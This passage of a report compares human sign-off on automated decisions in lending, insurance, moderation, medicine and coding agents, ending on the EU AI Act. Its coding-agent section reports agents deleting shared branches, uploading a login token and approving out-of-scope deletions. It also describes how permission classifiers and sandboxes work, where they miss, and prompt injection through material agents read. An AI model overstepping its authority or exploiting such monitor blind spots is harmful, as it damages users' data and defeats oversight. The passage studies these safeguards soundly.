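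### Risk, licensing or a shortage of clinicians?

Patient risk explains much of what the systems exclude. Doctronic can't renew addictive drugs, and Legion's software must pass on patients who show signs of suicidal thinking or mania, or who are pregnant. Risk doesn't explain everything, though. In October 2026 Utah allowed an AI to issue first prescriptions for acne, but a doctor must review every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). Doctronic's plan would eventually let software renew blood thinners alone. Many acne treatments are less dangerous than blood thinners, but a renewal rests on an earlier decision by a licensed clinician, and a first prescription doesn't. (The acne rule may also turn out to be only a first stage.)

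Britain offers a better test of the effect of licensing and similar rules. DERM can clear a skin lesion without a doctor, but radiation regulations require a human to sign off an AI's reading of a chest X-ray. Either system can miss a cancer, and the NHS is short of both dermatologists and radiologists. The main difference is that a law written for another purpose requires a person for the X-ray.

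The shortage of clinicians mostly explains who asks for an exception. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) identifies provider shortages and cost as the problems the pilot addresses, and Utah justified the Legion pilot by estimating that up to 500,000 residents lack adequate access to mental health care. A shortage gives a government a reason to waive a rule that requires a licence or a signature, as Utah did. But it doesn't determine whether the government will allow an exception, since Maine has barred AI from treatment decisions in mental health care.

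## Coding agents and the permission prompt

A coding agent is an AI agent that writes software. It reads and edits a project's files, runs commands on the developer's computer and tests the result. Early versions showed a permission prompt before almost every action that could change something. The companies that make the agents had set that rule themselves, so, unlike Doctronic in Utah, they needed no waiver to relax it. During 2026 they began to replace the user's approval with an automated check.

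### Why early agents asked first

Suppose a developer asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix an online shop that charges tax twice. The agent searches the project for the tax calculation, changes a few lines and runs the shop's tests, downloading any missing software they need. Under the original default, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "purposefully conservative", the developer had to approve every file change and every shell command (a text instruction to the operating system).

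Shell commands are risky because the same tool that runs a test can also delete a database. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that agents used inside the company deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared server after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live product's database. Each time, the agent was trying to finish its task and went further than the user intended. A permission prompt gives the user a chance to block such an action.

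### Approval fatigue

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks many users approve prompts without reading them, a habit known as approval fatigue. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that, because most of the commands an agent proposes are harmless. The rate at which Spanish police officers followed VioGén's ratings was likewise weak evidence that they accepted them without scrutiny.

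The ways users avoid the prompts are better evidence. Being asked to approve everything had led many people to stop checking at all. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed every Python program, and a Python program can do almost anything its user can. Users started a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar Python rules among OpenAI staff who used the company's coding agent, Codex.

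*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, of whom 48% said they read permission requests carefully and a third said they had become less careful over time. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers and found little sign that those who review code carefully are also more careful about approving actions. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance.

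Claude Code can describe how it will approach a whole task before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to take a single action. The gap suggests that people engage more with a question they can judge. A plan is in ordinary language and comes up once per task, while a command may be a dense line of code and the fortieth request that afternoon. The two rates don't measure how many errors users catch, since a developer may reject a safe plan because they prefer another design.

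The developers Wu and colleagues surveyed also step in mostly over the direction of the work. They interrupt an agent because it has misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), and less often because it is about to run a risky command (34%). An Anthropic study from February 2026 found that experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often, so approving fewer actions individually doesn't have to mean paying less attention.

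### How auto mode decides

Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator has chosen another setting. A later release made auto mode the default on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), a third-party guide.

Auto mode applies fixed rules first. According to Anthropic's configuration guide, it blocks commands the user has forbidden and still shows a prompt before commands the user has asked to be prompted about. It allows actions that only read files. It also allows edits inside the project folder, because developers can review and undo them with version control, which keeps a history of every saved change.

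Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to a *classifier*, a separate AI model that decides only whether to allow or block an action. It first makes a quick judgement that errs towards blocking. If that judgement is to block, the classifier examines the action again, reasoning step by step. It is meant to stop actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk, switching off security logs or sending internal data to an outside service.

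When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

The slower examination is a compromise between interruptions and safety. Anthropic tested both versions on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far:

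| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick judgement only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick judgement, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% |

If the classifier used only its quick judgement, it would block about one harmless action in twelve, and users would probably switch it off, as many did with the prompts. Anthropic accepted more than twice as many misses to avoid that. The 17% comes from only 52 cases, so the true figure could be considerably higher or lower.

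### One dangerous command among many

The most direct comparison of people with the classifier comes from an experiment that Anthropic commissioned. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with Claude Code in a practice environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and the firm recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode. The counts below are calculated from Anthropic's published totals.

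| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate didn't change.

The table also shows that these testers would have added little as a second check. If they had reviewed only the 116 commands that auto mode let through, they would have stopped six, or about 5%.

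The 13.6% could differ for other reviewers. The testers were not working on their own code and lost nothing if a command wiped the practice environment, so developers protecting their own projects may do better. Developers who have been clicking through prompts for months may do worse. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It chose clearly dangerous commands, which probably made them easier for the classifier too. The classifier missed 11% of these commands, compared with 17% of the real cases.

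People stop far more actions under other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying $12 travel insurance or reading private messages. Participants who approved each action individually stopped about 60% of these. They saw only 18 requests, in plain language, and more than a third were overreach, whereas Claude Code's users see a long run of technical requests that are nearly all fine. The share of bad requests a reviewer catches therefore depends heavily on how many requests arrive, how readable they are and how often one is wrong.

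### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval to sessions in auto mode, using data from May and June 2026. It took sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, from accounts whose owners had agreed to this use of their data. An AI model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of the harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live product's database. Harm scored 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

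Unlike the experiment, this evidence comes from real work, but the sessions were not randomly assigned to the two modes. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, so the manual sessions may have included more work that could cause serious damage.

Both percentages also depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose the two modes had the same number of sessions and each caused serious harm in ten, but the systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 400 auto mode sessions. The shares of flagged sessions with serious harm would be 6.3% and 2.5%, almost the published figures, even though the modes were equally safe. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published figures can't rule it out.

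Outside security firms have also attacked auto mode at Anthropic's request, and the company strengthened it in response to what they found.

### Limits that the user never stated

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of changes to a project's code) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

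An independent test suggests that this problem is common. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code, each with its own automated check, on 128 routine tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. Each task had a defined set of items that the agent was allowed to touch, but the request often didn't specify them. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete a project's old files without saying that it should delete only the user's own.

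Yang and colleagues recorded the agents' actions and submitted them to the checks again, with the original requests and then with one added sentence stating the limits:

| | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | The same, limits stated | Permitted actions blocked, original request | The same, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
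| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

These miss rates are far above the 11% in Anthropic's experiment because the actions were wrong for a different reason. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke limits that appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read. Deleting a colleague's files, for example, looks the same as deleting one's own. The samples are small, with only 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code, and the number its check got wrong varied between 10 and 16 over three rounds.

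Stating the limits also changed what the agents tried to do. In 384 runs that repeated all the tasks with the extra sentence, no agent proposed an out-of-scope action. Developers know which files are theirs, and the classifier often lacks that information, so a developer may prevent more damage with one sentence at the start than by approving dozens of commands later.

### Codex and GitHub's agent

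OpenAI's Codex still asks the user for permission by default, but less often than early Claude Code did. It runs inside a *sandbox*, a restricted area that the operating system enforces. By default the agent can read files, edit those in the current project folder and run ordinary commands, but it can't reach the internet, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It has to ask before leaving the sandbox. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommends this setting for most tasks.

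Users can switch on two looser settings. Full access removes the sandbox and the prompts. Auto-review keeps the sandbox but sends the requests to a second AI agent. That reviewer can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions, approves high-risk ones only if the user has clearly authorized them, and refuses those it rates critical. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions by agents inside OpenAI:

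| Stage | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Went to the reviewer and passed | 713 |
| Reviewer refused, agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer refused, agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

With manual approval, the same work would have produced 720 prompts instead of three requests for help. In tests on invented cases of overreach, the reviewer refused 90.3%. That is close to auto mode's 89%, but the cases were different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable.

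A sandbox restricts what an agent can do, whatever the agent's reason for trying. If the network is off, a command can't send a file to an outside server. The default sandbox also prevents the agent from changing the project's saved history, so a developer can restore earlier versions. However, nobody reviews what happens inside the sandbox, and the agent could still destroy work the developer hasn't saved to that history.

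Salerno and colleagues note that the coding agent from GitHub, a code-hosting service, can save changes to its own branch but can't put them directly into the project's main branch. The agent can work freely because its mistakes stay on a branch that the team can discard.

### What people still approve

Changes to live systems are the clearest case for human sign-off. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes ones personally, and 65% of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues want an agent to check in before it changes critical, production or security-sensitive code. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by Anthropic, reports that Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, uses auto mode for most of his work but switches it off and checks each action when an agent is working on production infrastructure.

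The cost rule explains the exception. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one action in 2,000 is dangerous and that a prompt takes five seconds of a developer's time, worth 10 cents. Using the catch rates from the experiment, the loss prevented per action is:

| Loss from one dangerous action | User alone | Auto mode alone | Extra from a user who reviews what auto mode allows |
|---|---|---|---|
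| $1,000 | $0.07 | $0.44 | $0.003 |
| $100,000 | $6.80 | $44 | $0.28 |

For a $1,000 loss, asking the user costs more than it saves, with or without auto mode. For a $100,000 loss, even the experiment's inattentive testers would be worth asking after auto mode has approved an action, and asking a careful engineer would be worth much more. The 10-cent estimate for the cost of asking is probably too low for long tasks, though, because an agent that stops for approval while the developer is at lunch loses an hour.

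People also generally review finished code before it becomes part of the product. Engineers at Adobe and at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, let agents work in auto mode, some overnight, and receive pull requests to review. OpenAI likewise advises developers to review Codex's changes like any other pull request. This checkpoint suits human reviewers better than the prompts do, because there is one result to examine and nothing has reached customers yet. But reviewers can catch only errors visible in the code, and the pull request won't show whether the agent leaked a password while writing it.

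Reviewers may struggle to keep up. Business users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, according to Anthropic, although this may be because keener users adopted it first. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 69% agreed that line-by-line review can't keep pace with the code agents write. AI is also doing some of the reviewing. Codex can review every new pull request automatically, according to OpenAI's *Review GitHub pull requests with Codex*.

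Auto mode's strictest rule is that its classifier should never approve sending passwords or private code to an outside destination, even if the user asks for it. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Of the developers Salerno and colleagues surveyed, 62% were stricter and would never give an agent access to sensitive data.

Some users add their own limits. An engineering manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or Slack messages because he doesn't want an agent acting for him when he communicates with another person. An engineer at Nuro has his agent draft reviews of colleagues' code, but reads each one before it goes out. These messages do little technical damage, but the sender can't take them back once a colleague has read them.

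### Shared mistakes and unclear responsibility

Willison (2026), an independent developer, accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour and that auto mode is better. But he notes that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more outside confirmation that it resists attackers who hide instructions in material the agent reads. He would rather run agents without access to any data or tools that could do harm, which is closer to the sandbox approach.

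A single classifier's mistakes are also more correlated than those of many separate reviewers. A tired developer misses a dangerous command in one session, but a blind spot in the classifier lets the same kind of command through in every session, as the faulty coverage check did with claims in the storm example. An attacker who finds the blind spot can exploit it repeatedly.

The test by Yang and colleagues gives this worry some support. Checks from three companies each missed most errors of the same kind, and using a stronger model from the same company didn't help Codex or Qwen Code. In Qwen Code, the same model proposed the actions and judged them. A second AI check may therefore add less than its catch rate suggests if it misses the same cases as the first. People may also tend to miss those cases. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but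 only 5% of those it missed, although the second figure is based on six commands.

The developers' reply is partly about design. Anthropic gives the classifier the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages it has read, so the agent can't argue for approval and hidden instructions that mislead it never reach the classifier. This doesn't help when both models misunderstand the user in the same way, and it is one reason the classifier can't check who owns the files a command affects. Anthropic says auto mode is not a "drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and Trębacz and colleagues warn against treating Auto-review as a guarantee of security.

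Responsibility is harder to settle. If an agent deletes a customer's records after a permission prompt, the user approved the deletion. In auto mode, a classifier built by the vendor allowed an action the user never saw, so the user, the employer and the vendor can each blame another. Kunsman says in Vorwerck's article that "you're still responsible for what happens." This rule is clear and gives users a reason to choose their settings carefully, but it holds them responsible for decisions they had no chance to make.

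The old arrangement was less clear than it seemed, because a user who approves 97% of prompts without reading them takes the blame for actions they haven't checked, much like the Cigna doctors who signed refusals in batches. To work out what went wrong, a company needs a record of what the agent did and what allowed it, but only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed log or audit their agents' actions.

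### From code to email and shopping

On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans from the following week. Many people use these apps for work other than programming, such as handling email and documents, but the studies Anthropic published in August cover only Claude Code.

Yan's experiment is closer to everyday use, and it shows that asking the user is an unreliable fallback there too. In one version, an AI model reviewed each action first and referred all seven overreaching ones to participants, who still approved 46% of them. In another, participants could set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions the software asked them about.

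Auto mode avoids some of this by blocking risky actions before involving the user. But its classifier mainly checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed at outsiders. Sending an email or buying a ticket is usually both irreversible and aimed at an outsider, even when the user wants it done. In these apps, the classifier will have to rely more on judging what the user meant to authorize, and most of its mistakes with code were in that judgment.

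## What the seven cases share and where they differ

Organizations in all seven cases let software make some decisions without human sign-off, but they differ in which ones. An American car lender lets software refuse a $25,000 loan, while at a California health insurer only a clinician can refuse a $350 blood test as medically unnecessary.

| Case | Software decides | A person decides | Mandated or chosen | Can someone undo an error? | Who bears the loss | Evidence on the catch rate |
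|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer loans | Clear approvals and refusals | Borderline applications, contradictory data | Mostly chosen | A refused buyer can try elsewhere, but the lender can't recall a bad loan | Lender if it wrongly approves, applicant if it wrongly refuses | None direct. Software beat underwriters in one trial, and did worse in the pandemic |
| Health insurance | Many approvals | Refusals on medical grounds | Mandated in many US states | Late payment, yes. Late treatment, often not | Mostly the patient for refusals | None. Cigna's doctors reportedly spent 1.2 seconds per refusal |
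| Home, motor and travel claims | Small payments, some refusals by fixed rule | Large or suspicious claims, many likely refusals | Mostly chosen | The insurer can pay late but rarely recovers a wrong payment | Insurer for payments, customer for refusals | None published |
| Social platforms | Most removals, some suspensions | Doubtful posts, appeals | Sign-off chosen, review on request mandated in the EU | Easily for posts, slowly for accounts | Mostly the user | Indirect. The success rate of YouTube appeals doubled when reviewers went home |
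| Chest X-rays | Some normal reports | All other images, and often the normal ones too | Mandated in the UK and some other countries | Often not, if the software misses a disease | Patient | None direct. A radiologist had also missed the software's most serious miss in a Danish test |
| Triage and prescriptions | Some harmless skin lesions, GP appointments | Suspicious lesions, emergency ratings, Utah's renewals so far | Mixed | A wrong appointment, usually. A missed cancer, often not | Patient | Weak. Doctors first questioned 9% of the AI's renewals in Utah |
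| Coding agents | File edits, most commands | High-stakes changes to live systems, finished code | Chosen | Edits, yes. Deleted data and sent messages, often not | User, employer and their customers | Testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands |

Only the last row has a true catch rate, from Anthropic's experiment. The other rows have substitutes, such as how quickly reviewers worked or how often appeals succeeded. Most of these organizations have published no evidence of whether their reviewers are worth the cost.

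The seven cases left public records because someone sued, a regulator demanded figures or a company wanted to advertise its product, so they are not a random sample. They overrepresent the worst human sign-off, which leads to lawsuits, and the best automation, which companies publicize. Firms also choose what to disclose. Allianz, for example, reports how much time its agents save but not how many errors its employees catch. Academic research only partly fills the gap, because most work on overseeing AI is either conceptual or tests people on artificial checking tasks, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). With six possible explanations for only seven cases, some will fit by luck, so pairs of similar decisions that organizations treat differently are better evidence than a count of the cases each explanation fits.

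### The size of the stakes

Within one organization, the sign-off a decision needs tends to depend on how much money is at stake. Home and motor insurers fit this pattern best, since software pays small claims and adjusters handle large ones. Banks likewise pass larger business loans to more senior people.

Across sectors, the size of the stakes predicts much less about whether a person must sign off. The car loan is worth about seventy times as much as the blood test, yet only the blood test requires a person to make the decision to refuse it. Social platforms are the worst fit, because someone who loses an account can lose their business, and a platform may still suspend the account without anyone examining the case.

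Even within one company, the amount of money at risk may not explain why some decisions are automated less often than others. Upstart automates far fewer of its home loans than its personal loans. Home loans put more money at risk, but they also take more paperwork. If automation rises as Upstart simplifies that paperwork, the paperwork was probably the bigger obstacle.

### Adverse decisions

Health insurance is the best evidence that people must approve decisions that hurt someone. Many states require a clinician to make the decision when an insurer refuses treatment, but not when it approves treatment. Far more insurers use or are exploring AI for approvals than for refusals.

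For chest X-rays, the split between software and radiologists reflects what software can do reliably more than which result is bad news. ChestLink issues only normal reports, which seems to support the explanation. But the more dangerous error is a normal report that misses a tumour, so a rule meant to protect patients from harmful machine decisions would have radiologists review the normal images.

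### Irreversible harm

Coding agents fit this explanation best. Claude Code edits a project's files freely because version control can restore them, but Anthropic advises people to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

Whether a decision can be reversed doesn't fully explain whether it needs human sign-off. Some English hospitals let DERM, the skin cancer software, send a patient home without a dermatologist seeing the picture, although nobody can undo months of growth if the mole turns out to be a melanoma. Irreversibility explains why a person must approve the refusal of an operation beforehand but not the removal of a post, yet it doesn't explain why California also requires a clinician to make the decision when an insurer refuses to pay for care the patient has already had. The insurer could correct that mistake by paying late.

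People also have to discover an error before they can reverse it. Lenders never learn which refused applicants would have repaid, and platforms often fail to produce the post that led to a suspension, so mistaken refusals and suspensions are harder to reverse than they look.

### Who bears the loss

The cost rule implies that an organization left to itself would drop sign-off on decisions that hurt other people and keep it on decisions that could hurt the organization. Social platforms largely behave this way. Users bear most of the loss from a wrong removal, and platforms mostly wait for them to complain.

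Allianz does the reverse. It fully automates about half of its pet insurance claims in Germany, although it bears the loss when the software overpays. In its Australian food-spoilage project, it sends likely refusals to claims handlers, even though the customer would bear most of the loss from a wrong refusal. A low payment limit limits the insurer's loss from each overpayment. Wrongly refused customers can complain or leave, so the insurer probably bears part of the loss from those errors too.

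Who bears the loss explains the quality of human sign-off better than whether it happens at all. Cigna's doctors signed the refusals, but the company had little financial reason to have them read the patients' records.

### Law and licensing

In the United States, a refused loan and a refused treatment can both do serious harm, mostly to the person refused. The clearest difference is that the law requires a lender to give reasons, while in many states it requires a health insurer to have a clinician decide. Legal requirements also seem to be the clearest difference between the two British cases, since chest X-rays need a human signature and skin lesions don't.

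The makers of coding agents introduced permission prompts without any legal duty to do so and later dropped many of them, so law can't explain their decisions. It also can't explain why Nissan's finance company underwrites more than half its loans by hand while GM's relies far more on software.

A Chinese lender even brought back human sign-off after removing it. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a firm that lends to small businesses in Zhejiang province. Loan officers made its lending decisions until 2020, and an AI system made them alone from 2021 to mid-2023. When regulators capped the firm's interest rates at 24%, it could no longer cover high risks by charging more. Competition was also pushing it to lend to a wider range of borrowers, for whom facts outside the records presumably mattered more. Partly as a side effect of the cap, the firm hired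 experienced loan officers to make the final decisions again.

The other explanations also partly account for why the laws exist. US lawmakers, for example, protected patients in a system where few people appeal and delay can cause lasting harm. But a rule can outlast its reasons, or cover software its drafters never imagined, as Britain's radiation regulations do.

### Volume and the cost of review

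Social platforms fit this explanation best, because TikTok removes more posts than its current moderators could realistically approve one by one.

Cigna kept its doctors' signatures on PxDx refusals but almost eliminated the review behind them, although by the same logic it should have dropped the signatures. When an organization can't drop sign-off, or has promised not to, high volume reduces it to a signature with little or no review.

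Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than permission prompts for single actions, although the law, the agent and the people who would bear the loss are the same for both. Users seem to give more attention to one readable question per task than to dozens of technical ones, which suggests a way to make review less work without removing it.

Of the six explanations, law matters most for whether a person has to sign a refusal, but volume and who bears the loss matter more for whether that person reads the file.

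### Why organizations keep sign-off that catches little

Sign-off can be worth keeping even if it catches few errors. Keeping underwriters helps protect against a crisis, and a hospital has to check ChestLink's reports for a while to learn how often they are wrong. Sign-off also establishes who is responsible.

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, is more critical. In a 2022 survey of 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms, he identified two flaws. First, people seem unable to do what the policies expect of them. Second, as a result, the policies legitimize faulty and controversial algorithms by promising a human check that doesn't work, so governments can keep using them without fixing the underlying problems.

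The EDPS describes a similar problem in medicine. IBM's Watson for Oncology recommended some unsafe cancer treatments, and its providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors. Many oncologists didn't have enough time, or didn't understand the system well enough, to challenge it. The EDPS warns that organizations may test a system less thoroughly if they expect people to catch its mistakes.

Utah's prescription pilot also partly fits Green's argument. The state used the doctors' review to justify continuing the pilot, although the doctors saw only the information that the AI had collected. Still, they did question some of the AI's decisions.

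Whether oversight rules do harm overall depends on what would happen without them. A rule makes things worse if the government would otherwise have fixed or abandoned a bad algorithm, but even a weak reviewer helps a little if the government would have used the same algorithm with no check. Green's argument is strongest for controversial systems that a government could not have defended without pointing to a human. It is weaker for health insurance, where companies refused claims in bulk long before lawmakers began writing rules about AI.

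*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) focuses on the reviewer. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it. Elish says this can happen by accident or by design.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level. The operators wrongly concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Less than two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. Elish argues that the coverage concentrated on the operators' mistakes and neglected the roles of the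 control room's designers and of the managers who had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters.

Operators can also be careless. Elish opens with the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. According to the EDPS, investigators found that the driver had been watching a television show on her phone, but they also faulted Uber for doing too little to ensure that she supervised the car. A court or newspaper that looks only at the driver will miss Uber's failure.

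Among the seven cases, coding agents fit Elish's concept best. A developer who approves a dangerous command after fifty harmless ones seems to be at fault, although the vendor decided how many prompts to show and what they looked like. Insurance fits less well, because patients have sued Cigna and UnitedHealth rather than the doctors who signed the refusals. There is no direct evidence in any of the cases that a company kept sign-off to shift blame.

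### When reviewers do catch errors

The usual reply to Green is that people fail as reviewers because organizations give them an impossible job. The EDPS paper lists four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. Reviewers need a way to intervene, the information to judge the decision, the authority to overrule it, and what the researchers call fitting intentions, meaning that they are trying to prevent harm. The EDPS adds that organizations must allow enough time for review.

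In most of the failures in the seven cases, at least one of these conditions was missing. Cigna's doctors had the authority to approve a claim but were reportedly signing refusals without the patient's record. The car-loan underwriters had time and information but wanted to win the dealer's business.

A recent experiment shows that people can improve on an algorithm's decisions under better conditions. In *The Power of Disagreement*, loan evaluators and an algorithm assessed applications together. Some evaluators had limited information about the applicants and others had rich information, and only some saw the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those of people or the algorithm alone.

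Tian Lu, one of the researchers, told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the improvement came from a fairly small set of cases. Evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons didn't overrule it much more often, but they chose better when to do so, typically when its reasons seemed to contradict one another. They refused fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. Too much disagreement with the algorithm made decisions worse, so simply telling evaluators to be sceptical would not have worked.

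Chen and colleagues found something similar in everyday work. At the Chinese lender, a loan officer spends about half an hour online with the borrower and the employee who took the application, then decides whether to lend and on what terms. Officers can ask about things that the AI's data may not explain, such as a lawsuit or whether relatives would help with repayments. By the researchers' estimate, the officers' loans earned more on average than the same loans would have on the AI's terms. (The study covers only approved loans, so it can't show how many good borrowers the officers turned away.)

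The officers contributed more when their notes contained information that is hard to put in a database, a difference of roughly 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points of the amount lent. Pressure to catch up with colleagues' approval numbers, a shared hometown with the borrower, and weak supervision of the employee who took the application each reduced profit by about 0.6 to 1 point. Officers also added less at peak hours and around public holidays, when they were probably tired.

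In July 2024 the lender began to judge officers explicitly on the quality of their loans as well as the number. After that, conflicts of interest did less damage but tiredness did more, so better incentives evidently don't make up for overloading reviewers.

Giving reviewers more information doesn't always help either. The EDPS cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described on paper. The clinicians chose less accurately when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a simple explanation. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a new display for people checking an AI agent's work, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final answers were not meaningfully more accurate.

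By contrast, *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) found that an assistant that cited the relevant evidence improved human review. Participants checked whether debt cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can give when the person sued doesn't respond. With the assistant, their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, they made 62% fewer errors about the balance owed, and they worked faster. A citation lets the reviewer check a specific claim against a document, whereas a plausible explanation can persuade without giving the reviewer anything to check. That may be why the citations improved accuracy and the explanations reduced it, though the tasks differed in many other ways.

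Intentions are the hardest condition to meet. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Those shown recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias were no more inclined to follow them than those shown recommendations from a system that wasn't. The professionals also tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A reviewer who shares the organization's aims will probably not correct a decision that serves those aims but harms someone else.

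So human oversight can work, but it is expensive to give reviewers the conditions they had at the Chinese lender. Half an hour may be reasonable for a business loan, but spending that long on each of TikTok's 104 million removals would take about 50,000 full-time moderators. Green's criticism therefore still applies to any rule that requires human review without funding the time reviewers need. As one remedy, the EDPS describes researcher Johann Laux's proposal to make organizations justify their use of a system and publish tests of how well its human overseers perform.

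### What the EU AI Act will require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to build systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including software that assesses people's creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as amended in July 2026). The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for malfunctions, interpret the output, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system safely. The oversight should be in proportion to the risk, the context and how independently the system acts.

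Article 14 generally doesn't require a person to approve each decision. A lender's software could refuse applicants on its own and still comply, as long as trained staff could monitor it, reverse a refusal and shut it down, though the GDPR's separate limits on fully automated decisions would still apply. Article 14 also sets no minimum time for reviewing a decision or minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on a machine, but overseers can still do so despite knowing the risk.

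Much therefore depends on the organization that uses the system. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) explains that under Article 26 these organizations must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It also discusses a new EDPS checklist for EU institutions, which suggests measuring how often reviewers detect errors as well as how often they overrule the system. Error detection is the more useful measure because a low rate of overruling proves little, as the case of the Spanish police using VioGén showed.

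These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July that year postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, the European leasing association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for credit assessment, and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

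Article 14 does require sign-off for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which can pick a person out of a crowd by their face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each catches half of the false matches and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch three quarters. The second person adds little if the same lookalikes fool both. EU or national lawmakers can waive the two-person check in policing, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A false match in those settings could lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

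## Which agent actions are likely to lose sign-off first

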